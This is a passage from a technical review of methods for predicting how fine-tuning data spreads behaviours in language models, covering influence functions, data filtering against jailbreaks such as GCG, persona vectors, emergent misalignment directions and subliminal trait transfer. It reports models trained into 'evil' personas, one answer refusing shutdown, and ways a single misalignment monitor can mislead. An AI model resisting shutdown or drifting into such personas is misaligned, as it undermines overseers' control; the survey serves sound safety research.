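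Grosse and colleagues also acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in modern networks. The damped formula instead approximates how the finished model would respond to further training on the example, with a penalty for moving its weights or its outputs on other data. They expect this more local approximation to miss changes in which training reorganises a model's internal representations. If a long alignment run causes such changes, influence estimates will probably miss them.

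Their results suggest that influence can follow meaning as well as wording. They looked for the pretraining passages that most increased the probability of an answer in which a chatbot refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but were otherwise unrelated, while for a model with 52 billion weights they were conceptually related to the answer. This matters for alignment transfer because honest criticism of a poem and honest medical advice share few words.

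### Cheaper approximations

The developer saves a lot of work by multiplying the behaviour's gradient by the inverse curvature only once, then taking the dot product of the result with each training gradient. The curvature matrix and the gradients of all the training examples still require a lot of computation.

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, adds up dot products over checkpoints and uses no curvature matrix. An influence function estimates the effect of deleting an example. If the data contains a near-copy of that example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the pair matters a great deal. TracIn instead divides the change in loss during training among the examples, so both copies get credit. In its ideal form, which records the change at every step, the influences of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss.

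Garima and colleagues tested TracIn on image data with 10% of the labels made wrong. They ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, and more than 80% of the wrong labels appeared in the first fifth of the ranking, compared with fewer than half when they used influence functions. The choice of checkpoints affects the result, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns. An early checkpoint mostly exposed mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one mostly exposed mislabelled trucks, presumably because the network learned the classes at different times. TracIn can also score an example that was never in the training data, as if the model had been trained on it at each checkpoint.

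EK-FAC keeps the curvature but approximates it. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the matrix from two much smaller ones, with about 17 million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC gets a set of directions from these two matrices, then re-estimates the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as an older iterative method and much faster.

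Random projection multiplies every training gradient by the same random matrix, which gives much shorter vectors whose dot products are, on average, unchanged. Longer projections are more accurate, but storing them for a large dataset soon takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces this storage in two ways. Because one example's gradient for one layer is a matrix of low effective rank, it approximates that matrix by the product of a column and a row, so a projected gradient of 32 by 32 entries takes up 64 numbers instead of 1,024. It also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature. Both approximations lose some accuracy, but the space they free allows a longer projection, which more than makes up for the loss.

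They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, which is small enough to retrain many times on different subsets of its data. For each test passage, they predicted each retrained model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset, then computed the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs.

| Method | Rank correlation with retraining | Storage | Time for 487 queries |
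|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |
| Projected gradients, no curvature | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| Projected gradients with curvature (LoGRA) | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |

Accounting for curvature produced most of the improvement here, and the plain dot product was almost useless. EK-FAC, the best of these methods, reached only 0.39, so even it only weakly predicts how a model's output on one passage depends on its data. LoRIF's advantage is its scale. Li, Le and colleagues ran it on a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. They could not retrain a model of that size repeatedly, so they checked only whether one more training step on the top-ranked examples raised the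 probability of the target response. By that measure, LoRIF did up to 2.2 times as well as LoGRA.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already questioned whether influence estimates work for safety. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones, then checked whether the training example with the highest influence on each of the model's harmful answers was one of the 20. With 20 harmless examples, it was in more than 90% of cases. With 230, the three influence methods they tried were right 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3% of the time, while picking at random would have been right 8% of the time. Comparing activations was right 97.7% of the time. They attribute the influence methods' failures to errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence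 itself, since a change in weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

These results are evidence against using influence to explain a single answer. They are weaker evidence against using it to filter data, because the study assumed that the examples labelled "harmful" were the influential ones and did not retrain without the top-ranked examples. Single answers may also be poor queries. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a violent answer about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions traced it to training data about legal terms and tax relief.

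Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the answer's gradient with the gradient of the model's activation along a persona vector for "evil". They tested both gradients on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment, in which half the examples were harmless, by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining. Both gradients reduced misalignment, but the persona gradient did so more reliably. Each took a little under 20 minutes per thousand examples. Training only on the top 10% to 20% of examples could make the model more "evil" than training on all of them. For instance, the full insecure-code dataset produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while a selected part of it produced a score roughly ten times as high.

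### Retraining on bad advice

The bad-advice experiments by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, are the most thorough test of whether an influence ranking matches the effects of training. They started from the result described earlier for wrong career advice, where removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered misalignment from about 45% to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

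The training set had 5,900 examples, and each run passed through it once. Paulo and colleagues asked each resulting model 44 questions, ten times each, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 9. They counted answers rated below 3 as misaligned, and such answers were rare before fine-tuning. The twelve runs per condition combined four random initialisations with three orderings of the data. When they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant, the results hardly changed, so shorter training does not explain them.

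Removal is an insensitive test, however, because the remaining four fifths of the data still contain plenty of bad advice. Paulo and colleagues got much larger differences by ranking the examples by influence, dividing them into ten equal bins and training a separate model on each. Compared with a random tenth of the data, the most influential bin gave a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher, and the least influential bin gave a rate about 20 points lower. The rate generally fell with influence across all ten bins, though not at every step, which suggests that the scores distinguish between examples throughout the dataset and not only at the extremes.

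An example's length and training loss don't explain the result, since they predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing it. The result also doesn't depend on using the same questions to compute the influence scores and to test the models. Scores computed from half of the questions worked just as well when the models were tested on all 44. WildGuard, the text classifier, also ranked the ten bins in roughly the right order, but with smaller differences between them. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that it rated least harmful, misalignment rose only to about 47%.

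What makes an example influential is less clear. One of the top-ranked replies tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. One of the lowest-ranked is merely unhelpful, recommending a free introductory course to an engineer with 14 years of experience. Influence was moderately correlated with how overconfident and how plainly wrong the advice was, but choosing examples by a model's ratings of such qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence.

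The influence scores may partly measure how strongly an example teaches bad career advice, not only how far the lesson spreads beyond careers. Models trained on the least influential fifth of examples gave bad career advice in slightly under 80% of cases, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full set. A developer trying to predict transfer needs to separate these two effects, which the experiment does not do.

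EK-FAC, which corrects for curvature, was only slightly better than the cosine between gradients at the end of training, on this dataset and on similar ones about cars and education. In the GPT-2 results, dropping curvature ruined the predictions. Either of two differences in method could explain why curvature mattered less here. Paulo and colleagues used the cosine, which removes differences in gradient length that the plain dot product keeps, and they averaged the behaviour's gradient over hundreds of answers instead of using one passage. No experiment has tested these differences separately.

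The scores were also specific to the model that produced them. For the advice about cars, rankings from most pairs of models correlated at 0.3 to 0.6. For careers and education, some correlations were negative. Rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering Olmo's training data with scores from Qwen or Llama models still worked to some extent, but the difference in effect between removing the top fifth and removing the bottom fifth was generally smaller than with Olmo's own scores. Using scores from a model in the same family did not help much, since the best substitute was sometimes from another family.

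### Filtering a million examples before training

The bad-advice study used a dataset in which every example was meant to be harmful. Developers more often have a large, mostly harmless dataset that may weaken a model's refusals without anyone noticing. Reddy and colleagues filtered one such dataset, Tulu 3, which has 939,343 examples. They ranked the examples by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses. They computed gradients only for the last four blocks of layers in Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, and used LoRIF's compact storage. Scoring the whole dataset took 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the highest-ranked 20% and called the rest SafeTulu.

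They then fine-tuned larger models on SafeTulu and on several alternatives. One alternative left out the fifth of examples whose text Qwen 3 8B rated least safe. Another used a gradient filter that He and colleagues designed in 2024 to find harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers, averaged over three training runs. The attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply.

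| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random fifth removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| Judge's worst fifth removed | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Earlier gradient filter | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for every model. Its lead over the next-best dataset was clearest for Qwen, at more than nine points. For Olmo and the larger Llama model, the lead was small enough that variation between runs could explain it. The models' rates of refusing harmless requests stayed close to those of models trained on all the data, as did their scores on most tests of ability, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. The improvement was smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a harmful request over several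 turns of conversation. Attack success fell from 43.0% to 36.3% for Qwen, and by three to four points for the others.

Scores from a model with 0.6 billion weights worked for models of other families, which is surprising given how poorly scores transferred in the bad-advice study. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Paulo and colleagues ranked examples that were all bad in much the same way, so the ranking depended on fine distinctions that models may draw differently. Tulu 3 mixes mathematics, code, conversation and safety training, and a rough distinction between these may be enough. Reddy and colleagues did not score the data with the larger models themselves, so it is unclear how much better a matched model would do.

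For Llama 3.2 1B, they also varied the share of the data removed.

| Share removed | Attack success, gradient filter | Attack success, judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| 5% | 35.0 | 36.3 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 35.0 |
| 20% | 30.3 | 39.0 |
| 40% | 39.0 | 43.0 |

Both filters helped at first and then did harm as they removed more data. At 40% removed, the gradient filter had lost all of its benefit. Reddy and colleagues conclude that each filter eventually runs out of harmful data and starts to remove examples that support safety. Consistent with this, the gradient filter at only 20% had removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two subsets made for safety training, including plain refusals of harmful requests. The gradients may reflect the subject that a refusal shares with an unsafe answer to a similar request, as well as the difference in behaviour. However,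 Reddy and colleagues did not test removing a random 40%, so some of the reversal could come from having less data.

### Does a good ranking amount to a forecast?

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still deny that influence estimates forecast transfer, because ranking examples in a known dataset is easier than predicting the effect of training on an unfamiliar one. The bad-advice ranking came from a model that was already misaligned, and a developer could not have used it to predict whether the misalignment rate would be 45% or 5%.

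The contributions of different examples overlap, which adding up their scores to get a total for the dataset, as in the GPT-2 comparison, would ignore. Removing a random fifth of the bad advice barely changed the misalignment rate, which would have fallen by eight or nine points if each example added a fixed amount. A small selection can also produce as much misalignment as the full dataset, since 5% of the examples, chosen for high influence, led to a rate of up to 60%. Paulo and colleagues note that their method cannot detect interactions between examples. A forecast for a full dataset would have to account for these interactions.

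Filtering happens before training, so it depends on a prediction even if nobody states one. Reddy and colleagues used a model that had never trained on Tulu 3 to choose which examples to remove, and the models trained afterwards were harder to attack, as the ranking implied. This amounts to a correct prediction of direction, that training without these examples would leave the model safer than training with them. A developer choosing between two versions of a dataset may only need to predict that direction.

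The case is still limited. A ranking does not show where harmful examples end and useful ones begin, and Reddy and colleagues had to train models at each setting to locate the turning point between 20% and 40%. Their evidence, like that of Paulo and colleagues, also concerns harmful behaviour. The same calculation would work with a gradient for honesty or for admitting uncertainty. Reddy and colleagues propose giving more weight to data that encourages a model to abstain when unsure, but they have not tested whether such data would make a model more honest elsewhere.

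## The case for overlap in representations

At each layer, a language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token, and some directions in this space correspond to traits. Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector along one of these directions. For example, adding the direction for flattery makes a model more flattering, and subtracting it makes the model less so. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is much longer than fine-tuning, so researchers who predict transfer from activations assume that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning mostly strengthen or weaken directions the model already has. If honest criticism of poems and bluntness towards someone in distress use the same direction, training on either should then change both, whereas training on one should not affect the other if their directions are perpendicular.

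*Where is the Mind?* (2026) applies this view to emergent misalignment. According to the paper, training on insecure code shifts a model along an existing "evil" direction because that lowers the training loss more efficiently than learning only to write insecure code.

Trait directions exist well before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for four traits from pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and used them to steer the finished chat model. Even directions from early in pretraining worked. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) adds indirect support from a model trained on synthetic tasks in five domains. The effects of further training on misaligned responses in one domain spread more to the others when the model had already learned the task well. The paper suggests one possible explanation, that well-learned tasks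 rely on computations the domains share.

### How activations enter the gradient

The first-order argument for gradients also shows what a comparison of activations leaves out. Take a linear layer with weight matrix W, which turns a token's input activation a into the output Wa. Let e be the error, meaning the slope of the loss with respect to each output. A small increase in the weight Wᵢⱼ raises output i by aⱼ times as much, so the slope of the loss for that weight is eᵢaⱼ. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product of e and a. To get the dot product of two such gradients, multiply them entry by entry and add up:

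g₁ · g₂ = Σᵢⱼ (e₁ᵢ a₁ⱼ)(e₂ᵢ a₂ⱼ) = (e₁ · e₂)(a₁ · a₂)

The dot product of two gradients is therefore the dot product of the errors multiplied by the dot product of the activations, and the same holds for cosines. Ren writes this out for a model's output layer, where the error is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the target. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses the identity to compute the gradient dot products between all the examples in a batch with a single backward pass.

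Representation overlap keeps the activation factor and drops the error factor. Suppose a layer receives an activation of two numbers and currently gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Task A trains the model to refuse a prompt with activation (2, 1), so its error is (−0.5, 0.5). The table compares A with four other tasks.

| Task | Activation | Trained response | Activation cosine with A | Error cosine with A | Gradient cosine with A |
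|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 1) | Refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 1) | Answer | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | (−1, 2) | Refuse | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | (−2, −1) | Answer | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Tasks A and C have identical activations and opposite errors. Activation similarity predicts that training on A will help C, but it hurts C, as the gradients predict. The gradients' dot product is 5 × (−0.5) = −2.5, so a step of size 0.1 on A should raise C's loss by 0.25, and the actual rise is 0.28. For task E, activation similarity predicts harm, but training on A helps. The conflict between A and C is realistic, because a safety dataset and a harmful one can contain the same requests with opposite responses.

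Real responses have many tokens, so the dot product of two responses' gradients sums a term for every pair of tokens, one from each response. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) splits each token's error and activation into the average over the response and a deviation from it. The leading term is the similarity of the average errors multiplied by the similarity of the average activations, so comparing average activations captures only one factor of one term. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (2021) describes a gradient more generally, as a list of activations, each multiplied by its potential effect on the output.

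Dropping the errors and forecasting from activations alone might still keep the forecast accurate for longer, although the derivation doesn't guarantee this. Errors shrink as the model learns, and they depend on the exact answers and loss the developer chose. Activations don't depend on the target answer or the loss until training changes the weights.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors recover some of the lost information by contrasting opposite responses. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) adopts an earlier method in which researchers instruct a model to show a trait, then to do the opposite, and collect its responses to a set of questions. The persona vector v is the difference in average activations at one layer between the two sets of responses.

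In the refusal example, the vector for refusing is the negative of the vector for answering. Their cosine is −1, so this comparison no longer leads to the wrong prediction that task C helps task A.

Liu and colleagues extracted such a vector for each value from the layer where steering with it had the strongest effect. When they ranked pairs of values by the cosine between their vectors, the rankings from different models and training setups had an average correlation of 0.84. Influence rankings of bad advice, by contrast, often carried over poorly from one model to another. The value rankings could agree across models and still be inaccurate, but the best activation-based methods reached a correlation of 0.45 with measured transfer between values.

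*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) compared directions for seven traits. The directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was strongest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. If overlap determines transfer, honesty training should make a model less sycophantic and perhaps more harmless. The cosines alone cannot confirm this, because they were measured before any honesty training.

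To forecast the effect of a particular dataset, one also needs to know how far its responses differ from what the model would write anyway. Chen and colleagues proposed the projection difference for this in 2025. Given a prompt x and its training response y, the model writes its own response y′, and the score is

v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where a(x, y) is the average activation over a response. Suppose that the persona vector for bluntness is (0.6, 0.8), the training response has activation (3, 2), and the model's own response has activation (1, 1). The difference is (2, 1) and the score is 2, so training on this response should make the model blunter. If the model's own response already had activation (3, 2), the score would be zero, however blunt the text. Averaging the scores over a dataset gives a forecast for the whole run.

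Kowal and colleagues derive this score from influence functions. They start with a training example's influence on activation along the persona vector, then substitute the identity matrix for both the curvature matrix and the matrix that describes how the training and test prompts share weights. This leaves the dot product of the persona vector with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, and they approximate that gradient by the difference between the two responses. The difference serves as an error term, so the projection difference partly restores the factor that plain activation similarity omits. However, it treats every test prompt alike, because the derivation discards the matrix that linked the test prompt to the training prompt.

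With the approximation, Kowal and colleagues scored a thousand examples in 142 seconds instead of almost 20 minutes. A simpler score, the vector filter, skips the model's own responses and took 57 seconds. When they filtered data and retrained, these faster scores did better than influence functions if the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice. They did worse on mistaken solutions to maths problems, where the vector filter sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. This is a serious weakness for predicting transfer, because a predictor matters most when the training data and the test questions differ.

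The vector filter worked well on OpenAssistant, a set of ordinary conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of the data that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The change in the evil score is small, but this test used real conversations rather than a dataset designed to cause harm.

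According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues also found that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character, then fine-tuned other models on the answers from one domain. The trait also appeared in the other domains, though less strongly for the evil character than for the other two. Fine-tuning the same models on incorrect advice without a deliberate character produced almost no misalignment. Because the topics were the same in both cases, this fits the view that transfer depends on which trait direction the data moves.

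### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A persona vector requires someone to name the trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning a large set of features and representing each activation with only a few of them. Each feature usually responds to one recognisable concept. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses these features to predict how fine-tuning a model on one subject will affect its accuracy on others.

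The researchers first estimate which features training will change. Worked examples in a prompt affect a model in some of the same ways as fine-tuning on them, so the researchers put training examples in the prompt and record the 100 features that change most. For Qwen2.5-7B and a set of 817 maths problems, 57 of these were also among the 100 features that fine-tuning changed most. They then put worked examples from another subject in the prompt, measure how much each of the 100 features changes, and add up the squares of those changes. A high score means that the subject uses many of the features that training is likely to change.

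They fine-tuned three models on the maths problems and tested them on subjects from MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 areas. The Pearson correlation between the score and the size of the change in accuracy was above 0.75 for each model. It was 0.77 when the training data was programming and 0.71 when it was conversations about mental health. Simple overlap between two subjects was evidently not enough to predict the outcome, because predictions made directly from the activations, without first identifying the features that training would change, had no meaningful correlation with it.

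Two features of the test make these figures less impressive than they look. The main comparison used the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The score is also a sum of squares, so it is never negative and cannot distinguish improvement from decline. This mattered little here because fine-tuning on maths lowered accuracy almost everywhere. Qwen's accuracy fell by 9.8% in engineering and 0.2% in law.

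The method worked poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model has no reference solutions to imitate and solutions placed in the prompt therefore predicted less accurately which features would change. The correlation became strong again when Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the features that had actually changed. Those features seem to determine which subjects are affected, but finding them required the training run that a forecast is supposed to replace.

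### A shared direction for misalignment

If narrow training strengthens a direction that the model already has, different harmful datasets should strengthen the same one. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues compared a misaligned model's average activations to find a direction that could induce or reduce misalignment. The directions from models trained on different datasets were very similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. The shift in activations also looks similar across prompts within one model. Zhang and colleagues, who studied why emergent misalignment is uneven, found moderate to high overlap between the activation changes on training prompts and those on test questions.

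In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) examined three published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The similarity between their activation shifts was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the model.

Nadaf also looked for the shared structure in the original model. He had it process identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, so any difference in activations had to come from the description. He extracted four directions this way for each of four domains, including code. The subspaces that these directions span had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance.

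Interventions give stronger evidence than similarity does. Fine-tuning on harmful data made 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When Nadaf removed the shared subspace from the activations throughout training, the rate fell to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning, produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

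These results do not show that the subspace carries only the spread of misalignment. Removing it during training also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the data was meant to teach, so the procedure may have stopped the model from learning to give bad advice. Removing it after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. When Nadaf instead blocked the weight gradient along the same subspace, the misalignment rate barely changed, at 26.6% against 26.7%. Knowing which activation direction matters is therefore not enough by itself to identify which changes to the weights would protect it.

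Whether the direction is general depends on the datasets. All three published fine-tunes that Nadaf compared were trained on advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to other formats and got the following average cosines.

| Model | Training data compared | Cosine between misalignment directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
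| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

Changing the data's format but not its content was enough to make the misalignment directions diverge. The difference also affected behaviour. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. A developer who used one "misalignment direction" to monitor every kind of training could therefore be misled.

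Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found both shared and separate structure in six fine-tunes of one model. All six often gave harmful answers, and classifiers that detected harmful behaviour from one model's activations also worked on the others, which agrees with Soligo and colleagues. But the models trained on medical, financial and sports advice nearly always chose a description of a misaligned AI as the better match for themselves, while those trained on insecure code, security and legal data always chose the description of an aligned one. In a preliminary analysis, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in every model. On the representation view, training can shift a model along one perpendicular direction without shifting it along the other, so a forecast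 of harmful answers may not apply to what a model reports about itself.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few aligned examples appeared to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in response length. A shift in average activations could reflect the same kind of superficial difference.

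### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a harder test because the training data contains no visible trace of the trait. In the standard experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers. A "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, is trained on those sequences and then names cats as its favourite animal more often.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect with a single vector. The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant amount, and the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. When the researchers removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference. When they added the vector to a teacher without the instruction,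 the preference passed to the student. Replacing the student's activation along its learned vector with the original model's value removed more than half of the effect, so the vector is the main cause but not the only one.

This account also predicts which traits will transfer. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how much steering with the teacher's vector made the original model favour the animal, then trained students. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the steering effect and transfer to the student was 0.752. Steering had no effect for four of the animals, and none of those preferences transferred. Steering worked well for the peacock, but the student had not learned the preference after two passes through the data and did so only by the tenth.

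The training data's gradient shows this transfer only weakly, as a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector. Students learned the preference reliably with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when the training loss fell about as far. Blank and colleagues attribute the difference to a small share of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which dominate plain updates unless Adam scales them down. A raw gradient dot product could miss the transfer for the same reason. The transfer also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, so a strong steering vector predicts transfer only under some training methods. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) finds that an error almost invisible in the gradient at one step can dominate the direction the student eventually learns. Correcting for curvature with the Fisher matrix recovers much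 of the right direction.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested whether representation overlap predicts transfer from one trait to another. The study trained students on data from teachers that favoured particular colours, animals, cities or trees, and measured how the probability of each of the 30 answers in each category changed. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75% of the 900 students, a trait other than the teacher's gained most.

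They compared several predictors with the measured transfer in 12 settings, all with Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine between the vector that the teacher's instruction produces and the vector that best promotes a given answer had correlations from 0.28 to 0.81. Steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector and recording how its answers changed did at least as well in 11 settings, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.81. Similarity between the teachers' output probabilities, which requires no access to activations, did worse than steering in every setting, sometimes only slightly. The correlations include each trait's effect on itself, so they slightly overstate how well the methods predict transfer between traits. Favourite colours are also very different from honesty or caution. Still, steering predicted much of the pattern of transfer using only the original model, even though the training data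 contained no clues that a human reader could use.

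## The case against forecasting from a snapshot

Fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, and the gradients change as it proceeds. Sceptics therefore argue that gradients measured at one point are of little use for predicting the result of a whole run, however well they predict the next step. Two tasks that look unrelated before training may be in conflict by the tenth step, and an early conflict may disappear without doing harm.

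### Adding curvature to the formula

With the largest of the terms that the first-order formula leaves out, a step on task A changes B's loss by

change in B's loss ≈ −h (g_A · g_B) + ½ h² κ ‖g_A‖²

where κ is the curvature of B's loss along A's gradient. The new term does not involve B's gradient at all, so no comparison of the two gradients can reveal it.

In the earlier two-weight example, A's gradient was (3, 1), D's was (−1, 3), and the step size was 0.01. The gradients are perpendicular, so the first-order formula predicts no change in D's loss. Suppose that D's loss has a curvature of 200 along A's gradient. The squared length of A's gradient is 10, so one step on A raises D's loss by ½ × 0.0001 × 200 × 10 = 0.1. The formula predicts that A's own loss will fall by the same amount. For task B, whose gradient has a cosine of 0.71 with A's, the formula predicts a fall of 0.05. If B's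 loss had the same curvature along A's gradient, it would rise by 0.05 instead.

Curvature also changes the gradient's direction. If D's loss curves only along A's gradient, the step of (−0.03, −0.01) changes D's gradient by 200 times the step, or (−6, −2). The table shows D over three steps, assuming A's gradient stays the same.

| Steps taken on A | D's gradient | Cosine with A | Total rise in D's loss |
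|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−7, 1) | −0.89 | 0.1 |
| 2 | (−13, −1) | −0.97 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (−19, −3) | −0.99 | 0.9 |

After a single step, two tasks that seemed unrelated become nearly opposite, and the damage then grows with the square of the number of steps. This may be why orthogonal projection protected factual accuracy only while Sun and colleagues kept recomputing its reference gradients.

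The curvature in the example is deliberately high. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 becomes unstable if the loss it minimises has a curvature above 200. But training on A does not limit the curvature of a loss it does not minimise.

The second-order term matters most for behaviour the model has already learned. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests is close to a minimum of the loss on refusals, where the gradient is nearly zero and the loss curves upwards. Almost all of the change in that loss then comes from curvature, and a cosine with such a small gradient may mostly reflect noise. When the model still has a lot to learn, the gradient is larger and the first-order term accounts for more of the change. The objection is therefore stronger against forecasts of what training will damage than against forecasts of what it will improve.

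### The theory of alignment collapse

Fine-tuning on harmless data often makes a model less safe, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses curvature to explain why. The paper disputes two assumptions that together imply safety should hardly change: that fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction, and that the directions that matter for safety stay fixed as the weights move. Under these assumptions, if safety depends on d of the n directions in which the weights can move, then on average a share d/n of the squared length of the move lies in those d directions. With 1,000 such directions in a model with 1.7 billion weights, that share is less than a millionth.

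Their own theory represents safety with a Fisher matrix, which approximates the curvature of the safety loss. They assume for simplicity that the model starts exactly at the minimum of that loss, where the safety gradient is zero and its cosine with any other gradient is undefined. "Orthogonality" here therefore means that the fine-tuning gradient is perpendicular to the directions in which the safety loss curves most.

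The theory also needs the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which bends the path that the weights take. Let g and H be the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and let t be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For very small steps, the total movement is

movement ≈ −t g + ½ t² H g

The first term describes movement in a straight line, and the second describes how the path curves. The second term can point into the sensitive directions, where movement does damage, even when g does not. This differs from the two-weight example, where the weights moved in a straight line and the damage came from the curvature of D's loss.

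Springer and colleagues combine three requirements into an "alignment instability condition":

- The curvature of the safety loss is concentrated in a few directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions at the start.
- The bend, H g, has a component in those directions whose size, weighted by the safety curvature, is at least γ.

If all three hold, the weighted movement into the sensitive directions grows at least as fast as ½γt² early in training, apart from small corrections. The damage is half the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as ⅛γ²t⁴. Doubling the length of the run would multiply that minimum damage by 16. If the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the damage would grow with t², and doubling the run would multiply it by four.

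The fourth-power law could explain why some models stay safe for many steps and then fail quickly. It is a less convincing explanation for the sharp drop in refusals within five steps that Springer and colleagues also cite, because a fourth power grows more slowly than a square at first. The proof also shows only that damage follows when the three requirements hold, not that ordinary fine-tuning meets the third.

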